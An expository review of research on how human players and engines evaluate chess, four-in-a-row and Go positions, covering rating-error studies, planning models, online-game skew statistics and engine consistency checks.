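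Strength explains 44% of the variation in players' average errors, each based on up to 56 answers. The figure doesn't apply to single answers, which also depend on the position and on chance. Chassy and colleagues contrast it with a 2012 study by Moxley and colleagues, in which skill and the quality of players' chosen moves shared only 15% of their variance, and suggest that evaluating a position is a better measure of intuition than choosing a move. They also acknowledge that their test had more items, which made it more reliable. Averages over many answers are steadier, so a longer test would tend to produce a higher percentage even if both tasks measured skill equally well.

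Strength predicted errors among answers that took up to four seconds, but not among those that took between four and five. The slow answers in Charness's study had shown a similar pattern. But relatively few answers in the later experiment were that slow, so a real relationship could easily have gone undetected.

### Comparing the errors with two simple strategies

An average error of 1.58 steps is hard to interpret without knowing how large the error would be for someone with no chess knowledge. Chassy and colleagues do not give such a baseline, but two can be calculated from their design with simple arithmetic.

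The seven levels have equal numbers of positions, so someone who always answers "equal" without looking at the board is off by 3, 2, 1, 0, 1, 2 and 3 steps across the levels, an average error of 12/7, or about 1.71 steps. Someone who picks a level at random has an average error of 16/7, or about 2.29 steps.

| Group | Elo rating | Players | Average error | Reduction compared with always answering "equal" |
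|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate masters | 2000–2199 | 14 | 1.58 | 8% |
| Masters | 2200–2399 | 15 | 1.52 | 11% |
| International players | 2400–2599 | 17 | 1.39 | 19% |
| World-class players | 2600 and above | 17 | 1.17 | 32% |

The reductions in the last column come from the same arithmetic, not from the published article. All four groups did much better than random guessing would, but candidate masters did only slightly better than someone who always answers "equal".

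Candidate masters may have learned more in five seconds than their average error suggests, because a large error in the scores can hide a good ranking. Suppose a player rates every position two steps too favorably for White, stopping at the top of the scale. Her error is two steps for every position from "decisive for Black" to "slight advantage for White", one step for a clear White advantage and zero for a decisive one. Averaged over the seven levels, her error is 11/7, or about 1.57 steps, which almost matches the candidate masters. Yet she never puts two positions in the wrong order, although she gives the three levels that favor White the same score. The backgammon networks similarly misjudged winning chances but chose good moves.

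Players' errors averaged 1.31 steps for simple positions and 1.50 for complex ones. Always answering "equal" would give an average error of 1.71 for both sets, because each contains the seven levels in equal numbers. Players' errors were therefore about 24% smaller than this baseline for simple positions and 12% smaller for complex ones.

Chassy and colleagues interpret this difference as evidence about how experts see a board. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus theorized that experts grasp a whole situation at once. Two of Chassy's group developed another theory, in which experts build up their impression from chunks, familiar groups of pieces they recognize as units. More pieces mean more chunks to recognize, so the second theory predicts larger errors in complex positions.

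The result fits that prediction, but it has other possible causes. The complex positions had about 40 legal moves, compared with 29 in the simple ones, so players also had more continuations to judge. The engine, Fritz, had more to calculate too, and its mistakes could explain some of the extra difference between its ratings and the players'.

### Why errors were larger in one-sided positions

Players' errors increased as positions became more one-sided, whichever side was ahead. Chassy and colleagues suggest that experts know less about extreme positions because they meet them less often and have little reason to study them. Players usually resign lost games, so they need to recognize a lost position but gain little from understanding it deeply. The researchers also warn that the pattern could result from the small number of positions at each level.

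One problem with their explanation is that players only need to recognize that a position is lost to rate it correctly, because the answer is then "decisive advantage". However, the sample probably left out many of the easiest cases. The researchers excluded positions with checks and threats of checkmate, and most players would already have resigned the most hopeless ones. The remaining decisive positions may have been hard to recognize as decisive.

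Players could produce the same pattern by answering cautiously, even if they understood extreme positions as well as any others. On a scale from −3 to +3, a player who isn't sure has a reason to stay near the middle, because an answer of 0 can be off by at most three steps, while an answer of +3 can be off by six.

Suppose a player looks at a position for five seconds and thinks White's advantage is decisive (+3) with probability 0.3, clear (+2) with probability 0.3, slight (+1) with probability 0.2, or absent (0) with probability 0.2. If she answers +3, her expected error is 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.3 steps. If she answers +2, it is 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.9 steps. The cautious answer is better on average, but it is wrong whenever the advantage really is decisive. When a position looks balanced and she is equally unsure in both directions, her best answer is 0, which is correct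 whenever the position is equal.

The table shows the average error at each level for four imaginary players. The third gives a rating halfway between "equal" and the correct level, alternating between the two nearest answers when the halfway point falls between them. The fourth is equally likely to give the correct level, one step too high, or one step too low, except that she can't go beyond the end of the scale.

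| Reference level, for either side | Always "equal" | Random answers | Goes halfway | Off by up to one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0 | 1.71 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Slight advantage | 1 | 1.86 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Clear advantage | 2 | 2.29 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.33 |

Caution and guessing both make errors grow toward the ends of the scale. Unbiased mistakes make errors shrink at the last level, because the scale cuts off overestimates. Ordinary noise alone therefore can't explain the pattern that Chassy and colleagues found, but the explanation doesn't have to be a lack of knowledge about extreme positions.

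The direction of the errors at +2 and −2, where a player can err either way, would help to tell the explanations apart. Cautious players would mostly answer too close to "equal", but they would still tend to rate decisive positions above clear ones. Players who couldn't recognize a decisive advantage would not rank the two levels reliably. Chassy and colleagues report only the size of the errors, so their published averages can't show which explanation is right.

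### What distance from an engine leaves out

Chassy and colleagues deliberately limited players to five seconds. Charness found that players who thought aloud spent about 10 to 15 seconds on each position they examined while looking ahead. Speaking probably slowed them down, but even a silent player could calculate very little in five seconds. The ratings are therefore first impressions, and the same players might have given quite different ones after three minutes.

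The reference engine, Fritz 12, also predates the use of neural networks to score positions, and a current engine would probably place some of the 56 positions at different levels. The article does not give the Fritz scores that separated the levels. For a position near a boundary, a difference of a few hundredths of a pawn could add a full step to a player's error.

Players may also have understood the levels differently. The published instructions do not specify who would play the rest of the game. A grandmaster who imagines two grandmasters may call an extra pawn decisive, while a candidate master who imagines two players of his own strength may call it a clear advantage. If Fritz's levels were closer to the grandmaster's standard, some of the stronger players' apparent advantage in accuracy would come from how they understood the levels.

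Players' errors against Fritz don't measure how much the players agree with one another, and wouldn't even if Fritz's ratings were perfect. If Fritz rates a position +1, two players who both answer 0 are each off by one step and agree completely. Two players who answer 0 and +2 are also each off by one step, but they differ by two. World-class players, whose average error was 1.17 steps, could therefore agree on every position or differ by as much as 2.34 steps on average. Every participant rated the same 56 positions, so the researchers could have calculated this agreement, but the article does not include it.

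Nor can the error show whether players are consistent over time, since each player saw each position only once.

### How far players look ahead

When players have more time, their ratings also depend on which future positions they examine. Gobet gave 48 Swiss players the same middlegame position and up to 30 minutes to find the best move while thinking aloud. Masters looked ahead an average of 5.0 plies (a ply is one move by one side), experts 4.6, class A players 3.7 and class B players (rated 1600 to 1800) 2.9.

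The differences between individuals were much larger. One master examined 177 positions, while one class A player examined four. Fifteen players chose a move that wins for White, three chose the second-best move, which gives White a solid advantage, and two chose moves that lose.

Gobet did not ask for ratings, but they would have varied with the moves each player considered. A player who found the winning move had a reason to call the position won, while one who missed it could reasonably have called it equal or a slight advantage, depending on the lines she examined. Their ratings would differ even if both players evaluated the positions they looked at in the same way.

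Looking further ahead doesn't necessarily make a rating more accurate, because the player must also judge the position at the end of each line. Studies by Holding and a colleague in the 1980s, which Gobet cites, found that strong players were better at evaluating both the position on the board and positions they anticipated. Holding thought search was central to chess skill and that other psychologists overrated the role of pattern recognition.

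Gobet and Simon (1998), in *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible*, replied that players use pattern recognition throughout the search. Familiar groups of pieces suggest moves to a player, who imagines one of them, recognizes patterns in the resulting position and repeats the process. Gobet and Simon accepted that stronger players search slightly deeper on average, but considered the differences small. Gobet's results fit this view: average depth increased by only about 0.6 plies for each 200 rating points. He also cited an experiment in which an international master and a grandmaster searched fewer positions than ordinary masters did.

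These studies rely on what players say while they think. A person may recognize a threat without mentioning it, or mention a move without really considering its consequences. With a simpler game, researchers can estimate people's look-ahead from their moves instead.

### A model of a four-in-a-row player

In four-in-a-row, two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a line wins. The rules are quick to learn, but the game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ unfinished positions, too many for anyone to memorize.

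To study how people plan in this game, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, built a model with ten adjustable numbers and fitted it separately to each person's moves. The model starts, like Shannon's chess program, with a formula that scores a board without looking ahead. It counts each side's connected pairs, unconnected pairs, threes and fours in a line, provided that the line still has room for four. A further term rewards pieces near the center. In a slightly simplified form, the score from Black's point of view is

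$$V(s) = V_{\text{centre}}(s) + c_B \sum_i w_i f_i(s,\text{Black}) - c_W \sum_i w_i f_i(s,\text{White}) + \varepsilon$$

Here fᵢ counts patterns of type i, and wᵢ is the weight this person gives them. The factors c_B and c_W change the value of patterns depending on whose turn it is. For example, a player with three in a line can win at once if they move next, but otherwise the opponent can block the line. The last term, ε, is random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, drawn again each time the model scores a board.

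Before the model looks ahead, it drops some patterns at random. For example, it might have a 20% chance of dropping each pair or three in a particular place. A dropped pattern stays missing throughout the search for that move. Van Opheusden and colleagues interpret these omissions as lapses of attention, such as failing to notice a diagonal threat.

The model then searches in small steps:

1. It scores the boards that result from each legal move.
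2. It discards any move whose score is too far below the best one. If the best move scores 5 and the allowed gap is 3, moves that score less than 2 disappear from the search.
3. It updates the earlier scores, assuming that Black chooses the highest score and White the lowest.
4. It follows the line that now looks best for both sides and repeats the process from the end of that line.

After each round, the search stops with a fixed probability. When it stops, the model chooses the move with the highest score, except in occasional lapses when it chooses at random.

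Pruning, or discarding weak-looking moves, saves effort but can miss a win. If a winning combination begins with a move that scores 1 in the example above, the model discards that move and never finds the combination. Two people with different pruning limits could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same board, even with identical weights and the same number of search steps.

In games between people, the model predicted 40.8% of 40 players' moves, far more than choosing empty squares at random would. The researchers compared it with 22 alternatives, and versions without the search or the omission of patterns predicted moves less well. In an eye-tracking experiment with ten people, the squares the model explored overlapped with those the players looked at (average correlation 0.535). Thirty observers who tried to tell its play from human play were right only 55.4% of the time, compared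 with 50% for guessing.

### What the position ratings showed

Van Opheusden and colleagues also had 40 people play against computer opponents for half an hour, then rate their winning chances in 84 positions on a seven-point scale. The scale's only labels were "losing" at one end, "equal" in the middle and "winning" at the other end. With perfect play, 28 of the positions were wins, 28 were draws and 28 were losses.

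The same people also made 84 choices between two possible moves in a position. The researchers fitted the model to each person's games, then used it to predict their answers in both tasks. It correctly predicted 58.6% of the choices, compared with 50% for guessing. For the ratings, the average correlation between predicted and actual answers was 0.377.

A correlation of 0.377 means that the predictions account for about 14% of the variance in a person's ratings. Because the model had learned only from moves, the correlation still shows that some of what guided a person's play also guided their ratings. The researchers also chose difficult positions to reveal differences between players.

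As in Tesauro's backgammon tests, this figure measures how well a model predicted people's answers, not how accurate those answers were.

The two tasks also can't show whether rating or comparing works better, because participants judged whole boards in one and chose between moves in the other, and a percentage correct can't be compared directly with a correlation. Neither result shows whether anyone gave conflicting answers in the two formats.

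### How one person could rate the same board differently

The model shows how one person might give two ratings to the same board without learning anything or changing their mind about what matters. Suppose a player gives a connected pair 2 points and an unconnected pair 1. Black has two connected pairs and one unconnected, worth 5 points. White has one connected pair and two unconnected, worth 4. Ignoring the center and whose turn it is, Black is ahead by 1 point.

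On Monday, the player notices everything and gets +1. On Thursday, she overlooks one of Black's connected pairs and gets −1. If she had overlooked White's connected pair instead, she would have got +3. With the same weights, she can therefore rate the position as slightly better for either side or as a larger advantage for Black.

Omissions would often change which patterns a player notices when she sees the same board on two different days. In one of the experiments, the fitted omission rates averaged roughly 0.2. At that rate, the probability that she notices a given pattern on only one of the days is 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. For a board with five relevant patterns, the chance that she notices exactly the same set on both days is 0.68⁵, or about 15%.

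Random noise adds more variation. Even if the player notices every pattern, noise with a standard deviation of 1 would make the score of +1 negative about 16% of the time. The noise represents everything that affects her judgment but isn't in the formula, so it doesn't correspond to a single mental process.

The length of the search also varies. If the chance of stopping is 2% after each round, the search lasts 50 rounds on average, but about 18% of searches would end within 10 rounds and about 13% would continue beyond 100. A winning line that takes 40 rounds to find would therefore affect only some of her ratings.

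The depth at which a player stops searching can also bias her rating. Suppose Black has ten moves, White has ten replies to each, and all the resulting positions are in fact equal, but each evaluation has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. If Black looks only at her own moves and takes the best score, she will on average think she is about 1.5 points ahead, because the best score is the one with the largest error in her favor. If she looks one ply deeper and assumes that White will choose the reply with the lowest score for her, she will typically think she is about 0.7 points behind.

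This example assumes a complete two-ply search, while the four-in-a-row model explores some lines much further than others. The same effect can still occur when a search stops after one side's move but before the other side's best reply. This may help explain why a player can feel confident about a plan until she considers her opponent's reply.

The model probably exaggerates some of this variation. Van Opheusden and colleagues acknowledge that its random rule for ending a search is less sensible than the way people decide when to stop. The model also has no memory of earlier boards, whereas a person who sees the same board again after five minutes may remember her previous rating.

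More thinking time might not remove the inconsistency either. In another experiment, 30 people played with limits of 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. They planned further ahead when they had more time, but they did not play measurably better. In the fitted model, they also overlooked more patterns at the longer limits, which could have cancelled the benefit of deeper planning. The researchers offer this only as a possible explanation, because they inferred the omissions from players' moves.

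### The missing repeat ratings

Van Opheusden and colleagues came close to collecting the data needed to test these predictions, but nobody in their study rated the same board twice. They invited 30 people to five sessions, no more than two days apart, and asked for position ratings in three of them. They divided 180 boards into three sets of 60 and showed a different set each time, which prevented participants from relying on memory of their earlier answers.

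As of October 2026, there appear to be no published measurements of how consistently a player rates the same chess or four-in-a-row positions on different days, or of how closely players agree when they rate the same positions independently. Variation within one person's ratings is therefore still a prediction of the model, whose developers added noise and omissions to fit people's moves on different boards.

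Repeat ratings would also make the correlation of 0.377 easier to interpret. If a person's ratings on two days correlated at 0.5, even a perfect prediction of her lasting opinions would correlate with one day's ratings at only about 0.71, the square root of 0.5. If the two days correlated at 0.2, the limit would be about 0.45, and the model would already be close to it. We can't tell from the present data whether the remaining errors come mostly from the model or mostly from changes in people's answers.

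A repeat test could also check whether people become more consistent with practice. Participants gained about 90 Elo points over the five sessions. The researchers attributed 46 points to fewer omissions and 36 to deeper planning, while the weights people gave different patterns did not improve. *Searching for answers* (2023), a short commentary on the experiments, relates the deeper planning to the long debate over whether expertise comes mainly from recognizing patterns or from looking ahead.

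The fitted omission rate fell by about 0.05 between the first session and the last. A drop from 0.22 to 0.17, for example, would lower the chance of noticing a particular pattern on only one of two occasions from about 34% to 28%. Practice should make people's ratings somewhat more repeatable, but after five sessions a player would still often base two ratings of the same board on different patterns.

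## Chess positions an engine calls equal but people do not

In the five-second test, even world-class players' ratings differed from the engine's by more than one step on average. Some of that difference may not have been error, because the players may not have been assuming perfect play. To test whether positions an engine calls equal are also equal in human play, researchers need positions with a stable engine evaluation and many human games, both of which online chess provides.

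### Human results from 1,661 equal positions

*Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (Park, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, uses common opening positions from games played on the chess site Lichess in October 2025. Stockfish 18 searched 7,465 candidates to a depth of 28 plies. Park kept the 1,661 whose final evaluation was within 10 centipawns of zero and had changed little late in the search. These positions came up 16.1 million times in about nine million games, mostly blitz.

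White's raw score from a position can be misleading, because the players who reach it with White may be stronger than their opponents. Park therefore estimated how much White should score from the gap between the players' ratings, their general level and the time control. The skew of a position is the average difference between the actual and expected results:

$$\delta = \text{average of}\,\big(\text{White's result} - \text{White's expected score}\big)$$

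Suppose the ratings predict that White will score 54% from a position, and White scores 49%. The skew is −0.05, or five percentage points in Black's favor, even though the raw result is almost balanced. Between equally rated players in these blitz games, zero skew means that White scores 51.5%, because White usually has a small advantage from moving first.

Most skews were small. Their median size was about 1.8 percentage points, which is probably a little too high because chance pushes measured skews away from zero. In 71 positions, two separate groups of players showed a skew of at least five percentage points in the same direction, about what a player gains from a 50-point rating advantage. Four positions reached ten percentage points, but two of them are consecutive positions in the same forced line, so Park counts three independent cases.

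The strongly skewed positions include sharp gambits and quiet setups with no tactics in sight. Some favor White and others favor Black.

### What the replication slope means

A skew of two points could easily be luck. To check, Park randomly divided the accounts into two groups and kept only games between accounts in the same group. This gave each position two skews, calculated from separate sets of accounts.

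Some openings suit one side in general, so Park also subtracted the average skew of each opening family. The remaining skew in one group predicted the remaining skew in the other with a replication slope of 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.74). If White does ten points better in a position than in related positions in the first group, White should do about seven points better in the second. When Park shuffled the second group's skews among positions in the same family, none of 1,000 shuffles produced a slope that high.

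Luck can produce a slope below 1 even if the two groups play the same way. Suppose a position has a measured skew of six points in the first group, four of them real and two due to luck. The second group will tend to show only the four real points, which gives a slope of 4/6, or 0.67. Park estimated that about 66% of the variation in the first group's skews was real, so luck can account for nearly all of the slope's shortfall from 1.

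This also explains why the slope rises for positions with more games, since luck matters less in a larger sample. Among the 150 positions that came up at least 8,000 times in the first half of October, the slope was 0.94, and Park estimated that 87% of the variation among them was real. After a correction for luck, the slope was close to 1 at every popularity threshold Park used.

The pattern also lasted. The skews in October predicted those in June 2026 with a slope of 0.90, and the slope was 1.01 in June games between accounts that weren't in the October analysis.

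The slope fell to about 0.56 when Park used only one position from each game, mainly because this discarded a lot of data. It fell from 0.68 to 0.53 when Park subtracted each account's usual tendency to do better or worse than its rating predicts, so lasting differences between players could account for up to about a fifth of the slope. There were too few games with long time limits to show whether the pattern holds in them.

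### Difficulty or preparation

Move times suggest that the skew affects how people play as soon as they reach the position. In the strongly skewed positions, players on the less successful side averaged 4.2 seconds on their next move, compared with 2.5 seconds for players on the more successful side. In similar positions with little skew, the average was 3.2 seconds.

The less successful side may have had a harder decision. But the other side also moved faster than usual, as players do when they have studied a line at home. A gambit player may know the next six moves by heart while the opponent is seeing them for the first time. Park can't separate these explanations because players choose their openings. Separating them would take an experiment that randomly assigns players to the two sides of a position, which Park has planned.

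A commentator predicting this game should consider that gambit players usually come prepared. But a rater who has to imagine two players dropped into the position without warning should ignore preparation.

Park measured game results. Nobody rated the 1,661 positions, so the study can't show whether people notice the skews. It does show that a person who prefers Black in a position evaluated at 0.00 could be making an accurate forecast.

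### How hard an evaluation is to hold

Results may be uneven partly because one side has fewer good moves to choose from. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (Barthelemy, 2025) studies the related problem that an engine's evaluation is of little practical use to a player who can't find the sequence of best moves behind it.

Barthelemy compares the best and second-best moves at each turn. If the gap between them is Δ centipawns, he assumes that a player finds the best one with probability

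$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/\Delta_0}}$$

Here Δ₀ represents how small a difference the player can detect. He sets it at 10 centipawns for experts, 50 for intermediate players and 100 for beginners. Multiplying the probabilities over eight plies gives the chance of finding the whole sequence, P. The entropy of the sequence, in bits, is

$$S = -\log_2 P$$

An entropy of zero means that the best move is always obvious. Eight bits means that the player has two equally good moves to choose from at every ply. The table applies the formula to an imaginary sequence in which the best move is always 50 centipawns better than the next best.

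| Player | Chance of finding each move | Chance of finding all eight | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 62% | 2% | 5.5 bits |
| Intermediate | 73% | 8% | 3.6 bits |
| Expert | 99% | 95% | 0.1 bits |

Barthelemy calculated the entropy of about 9,500 positions from 100 games at the 2023 World Rapid Championship. Entropy averaged between 6 and 7 bits throughout the game with the beginner setting, but was often below 4 with the expert setting, a level he considers manageable. For experts, the difficult sequences were concentrated in positions where neither side was ahead by more than a pawn, and these made up about 64% of the total. For the weaker settings, difficult sequences were common over a much wider range of evaluations.

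The three skill levels are settings in a formula, based on rough estimates from earlier research. All the positions came from elite games, and no beginners took part.

Expected loss is a better guide than entropy to how hard an evaluation is to maintain. It is the chance of missing the best move multiplied by the gap in value between the two moves. If two moves are equally good, entropy is high because a player has only a 50% chance of choosing the engine's favorite, but the other move loses nothing. With the beginner setting, a player loses an average of 2.4 centipawns per move when the gap is 5 centipawns and 27 when it is 100. With the expert setting, the average loss is almost zero when the gap is 100.

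Both players can therefore easily hold an equal position with many adequate moves, but only an expert can easily hold one with a single adequate move at each turn. If White has to find most of these single moves, weaker players will tend to do worse with White even though the engine's evaluation is zero. The sharp-line example had the same structure. Barthelemy's entropy adds up both sides' difficulties, so it can't show which side has the harder task.

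Park found some support for this account. In the strongly skewed positions, Stockfish more often strongly favored one move, and its evaluation changed more as it searched deeper. The differences were modest, and the quiet positions show that sharpness isn't the only cause.

The average skew fell only from 2.8 points in games with an average rating below 1500 to 2.4 points in games above 1800. If the skews came only from moves that weaker players miss, the fall should have been larger. Even this small fall is hard to interpret, because stronger players draw more often, which reduces measured skews whatever their cause.

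### What a pawn is worth at different ratings

Skill matters more directly when one side is ahead. Players' average score, plotted against the evaluation of the position, follows an S-shaped curve almost perfectly, according to *depth of satisficing* (2015), an article on a computer science blog. *Sliding-Scale Problems* (2018), from the same blog, describes how the curve changes with the players' ratings.

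Across more than 100,000 moves from games between players rated within 10 points of 2000, an advantage of one pawn gave an expected score of about 70%. A rating advantage of about 150 points has the same effect.

The exchange rate applies only to players rated near 2000. The curve is steeper for stronger players and flatter for weaker ones, who more often fail to use an advantage or throw away completely winning positions. An extra pawn makes little difference to a beginner but may almost decide a game for a world champion.

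A person who gives a one-pawn advantage a 70% chance of winning is therefore about right for two players rated 2000, too optimistic for two beginners and too cautious for two world-class players. Lichess's conversion into winning chances has the same problem as Stockfish's. As Park points out, Lichess's formula comes from games by players rated about 2300, so the percentage a beginner sees is a forecast for much stronger players.

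### Why errors grow with the advantage

Centipawn ratings also leave open what counts as a mistake. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan measured errors by comparing the engine's evaluation of the best move with its evaluation of the move a player chose. He found that players lose the fewest centipawns per move, on average, when the position is equal, and lose more as either side's advantage grows.

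Regan and Biswas, in *Psychometric Modeling of Decision Making Via Game Play*, correct for this with a logarithmic scale. If the best move is worth v₀ pawns and the chosen move vᵢ, and both favor the same side, the scaled difference is

$$\delta_i = \big|\ln(1+|v_0|) - \ln(1+|v_i|)\big|$$

A half-pawn drop has a scaled size of 0.41 when it goes from +0.5 to 0, but only 0.15 when it goes from +2.5 to +2.0.

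The formula suggests that people judge differences in value relative to how far ahead one side already is, much as a ten-dollar discount seems large on a book and trivial on a car. *Sliding-Scale Problems* favors this explanation because errors increase steadily from zero. If players only changed their strategy when well ahead or behind, the change might be expected mainly in one-sided positions.

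Haworth, Biswas and Regan's *A Comparative Review of Skill Assessment* lists two other possible causes. Players who are ahead may avoid the sharpest lines, even when those lines have the highest evaluation. The engine may also detect a win more clearly once a position is decisive, which would exaggerate the difference between moves. Unlike the first explanation, neither of these involves a limit on what people perceive.

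Another reason for caution is that, for players rated 2000, two mistakes that lose the same number of centipawns aren't always equally serious. If a one-pawn advantage is worth 70% for these players, a simple S-shaped curve gives about 60% for half a pawn, so a drop from +0.5 to 0 lowers the figure by 10 percentage points. A drop from +2.5 to +2.0 lowers it by only about 5, from 89% to 84%. A player who pays less attention to the second drop may be judging its effect on the result correctly.

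Measuring errors in expected score instead of centipawns does not by itself solve the problem, because the researcher must first choose a rating for the curve. *Sliding-Scale Problems* considers the engine's rating, the player's own rating and a standard value such as 2000, and finds none of them satisfactory. The engine's curve describes inhuman play, using the player's own rating is circular if the aim is to estimate that player's strength, and a standard value is arbitrary.

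If people perceive differences relatively, they should find it harder to tell a clear advantage from a decisive one than an equal position from a slight advantage. Masters' larger rating errors in one-sided positions fit this prediction. Regan's evidence comes from moves, though, and a player who knows exactly how far ahead he is can still choose a safe move.

Neither the curves nor the scaling can explain Park's skews, because at an evaluation of zero neither side is ahead and the curves give 50% at every rating. A position can therefore favor one side in human play for reasons that the evaluation and the players' ratings together don't capture.

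### How consistent the engines are

So far, this section has used the engine's evaluation as the reference. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tested whether it is reliable enough to use this way. They couldn't check evaluations against the truth, so they compared the engine's scores for pairs of positions that must have the same value. If the scores differ, at least one is wrong.

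They used four tests:

- **Rotation and reflection:** Without pawns or castling, turning the board around or reflecting it changes nothing about the game.
- **Color swap:** If White and Black exchange positions and the turn passes to the other side, the value for the player to move stays the same.
- **Forced move:** If a player has only one legal move, making it can't change the value.
- **Recommended move:** The value should stay about the same after the engine's own best move.

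The researchers mainly tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that plays far better than any human. It scores positions from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. A difference of 0.05 is 2.5 percentage points of expected score, and a difference of 0.25 is 12.5 points. The researchers also tested Stockfish 15.1, converting its scores to the same range. The table shows how often the scores differed by more than these amounts.

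| Test | Leela, above 0.05 | Leela, above 0.25 | Stockfish, above 0.05 | Stockfish, above 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation and reflection | 20.2% | 0.6% | 7.5% | 3.6% |
| Recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 25.6% | 5.1% |
| Forced move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 11.1% | 2.8% |
| Color swap | 0.4% | 0.01% | 25.0% | 4.7% |

The two engines' rates aren't directly comparable because Stockfish reports a win as certain sooner than Leela does, which makes large differences between its evaluations more common. The rotation test also used artificial positions without pawns, which rarely occur in master games.

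Large failures were rare, but in one position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it put Black's chance at zero because White could force checkmate.

When Leela examined 3,200 positions per search instead of 400, the share of recommended moves with a difference above 0.05 fell from 19.5% to 6.5%, and the share with a difference above 0.25 fell from 0.2% to 0.03%.

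These results are for engines from 2023. Park's checks of newer versions instead test whether an evaluation holds under a deeper search and whether a second engine agrees. When Stockfish 18 searched to a depth of 36 plies instead of 28, 267 of the 1,661 positions (about one in six) moved outside the 10-centipawn band and so no longer met the study's definition of equal.

The typical skew is small enough that slight errors in Stockfish's evaluations could explain it. If Stockfish had misjudged some positions slightly, the side with the real advantage would score better in every group of players, and the skew would repeat as Park found. However, the slope was still 0.67 without the 267 positions, and small differences in evaluation within the band accounted for only about 2% of the variation in skew between related positions.

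A recent version of Leela scored 1,660 of the 1,661 positions within 0.15 of zero, which Park counted as equal. On Leela's scale, that range allows an advantage of up to 7.5 percentage points, about four times the median skew. The check therefore rules out gross errors by Stockfish but not a real advantage of a few percentage points.

### Separating human error from a different assumption

The gap between a person's score h and an engine's score e has three parts, if both use expected score:

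$$h - e = \underbrace{(h - V^{\pi})}_{\text{rater's error}} + \underbrace{(V^{\pi} - V^{*})}_{\text{different players}} + \underbrace{(V^{*} - e)}_{\text{engine's error}}$$

Suppose a position is a draw with perfect play, so its perfect-play value V* is 0.50, and the engine correctly gives that value. The rater is thinking of club players (π), who score 0.40 with White from this position, and answers 0.35. That is 0.15 below the engine's value, but only 0.05 of the gap is the rater's error. The other 0.10 comes from mistakes that club players will make, which the rater was right to expect.

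If the rater had been thinking of grandmasters, who might score 0.48 from the same position, an answer of 0.35 would have an error of 0.13. Researchers can't calculate how much of the difference from the engine's value is error unless they know which players the rater had in mind.

Park's skews estimate the middle part, the difference between human and perfect play, for common openings in fast online games, provided that the positions really are equal. The difference is usually about two percentage points, though it reaches ten or more in a few positions. Two points is too little to turn "equal" into a clear advantage, so most large disagreements about quiet, equal openings are more likely to come from the rater than from this difference. When one side is a pawn ahead, the value depends much more on who is assumed to be playing, so a large gap between the rater and the engine is weak evidence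 of error until the rater has said who the players are.

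## Go: professional judgment beside AlphaGo's and KataGo's estimates

A chess player who can't see far ahead can still count the pieces to help judge a position, but Go offers much less to count. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, where they stay unless captured. Captures are often few, so both sides usually have about the same number of stones on the board. The player who ends up with more of the board wins, but in the middle of the game most of it doesn't securely belong to either player.

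### Why a count says little in mid-game

Under Chinese rules, every point that a player occupies or surrounds at the end counts as one. White also receives komi, a fixed number of points for moving second. To estimate the margin, a rater has to predict where the borders will be and which groups of stones will survive. If a group of ten stones dies, those ten points go to the opponent instead of the group's owner, which changes the margin by 20. A stone on the side of the board may also do nothing for a hundred moves, then save a group that runs toward it from a corner.

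In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how much uncertainties about different parts of the board depend on one another. They used KataGo, an open-source engine that predicts who will own each point. They added a stone at a random empty point, ran KataGo again, and recorded which groups and contested areas changed together. By repeating this many times, they produced a network of links and a single number for the whole board, which they call tension. Tension is high when one move can affect several groups and areas at once.

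Tension rose in the opening, peaked in the middlegame and fell as groups became settled. It was largely independent of who was ahead. When tension is high, a rater can't judge each corner separately and add up the results. This measure of tension comes from an engine's forecasts, though, so it doesn't directly show how difficult people find a position.

### How AlphaGo learned to evaluate a position

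*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives the length of a typical Go game as about 150 moves, with 250 legal choices per move, compared with 80 moves and 35 choices in chess. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, the program it describes, judges positions partly with a value network, which predicts the result from the board on a scale from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win). A prediction of 0.4 means a 70% chance of winning.

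The researchers first trained the network on complete human games from an online Go server. Successive positions in a game differ by only one stone but share the same result, so the network memorized the results of particular games. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones.

DeepMind's researchers then generated 30 million positions, each from a separate game that AlphaGo's strongest move-choosing network played against itself. The errors became 0.226 in training and 0.234 in testing. The drop in testing error from 0.37 to 0.234 doesn't measure the improvement exactly, because the two tests used different kinds of games. The gap between training and testing errors is better evidence of improvement, and it shrank from 0.18 to less than 0.01.

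Silver and colleagues also tested the network on positions from human expert games. Its error fell as the game progressed. Some of this fall would occur even with perfect forecasts, because the result becomes more certain. If a loss counts as 0 and a win as 1, a correct forecast of 50% has an average squared error of 0.25, while a correct forecast of 90% has one of 0.09. A large error in the opening therefore doesn't always mean that a network or a person judged the position badly.

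The forecast also assumes particular players. In the notation used for values earlier, the network relies on two approximations:

$$v_\theta(s) \approx V^{\pi}(s) \approx V^{*}(s)$$

Here v_θ is the network's output and π is the move-choosing network that played both sides of the training games. Silver and colleagues wanted the perfect-play value V* but could only estimate the value under π. Without looking ahead, π won 85% of its games against Pachi, a program with a strong amateur rank. v_θ is therefore a forecast of the result when two copies of a strong program play each other. People watching a match might get quite different results if they played on from the same position, as players do in chess.

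AlphaGo played less well with another value function, built from a network that imitated human experts. That function might still have predicted the results of human games better, since playing well and forecasting human games accurately are separate aims.

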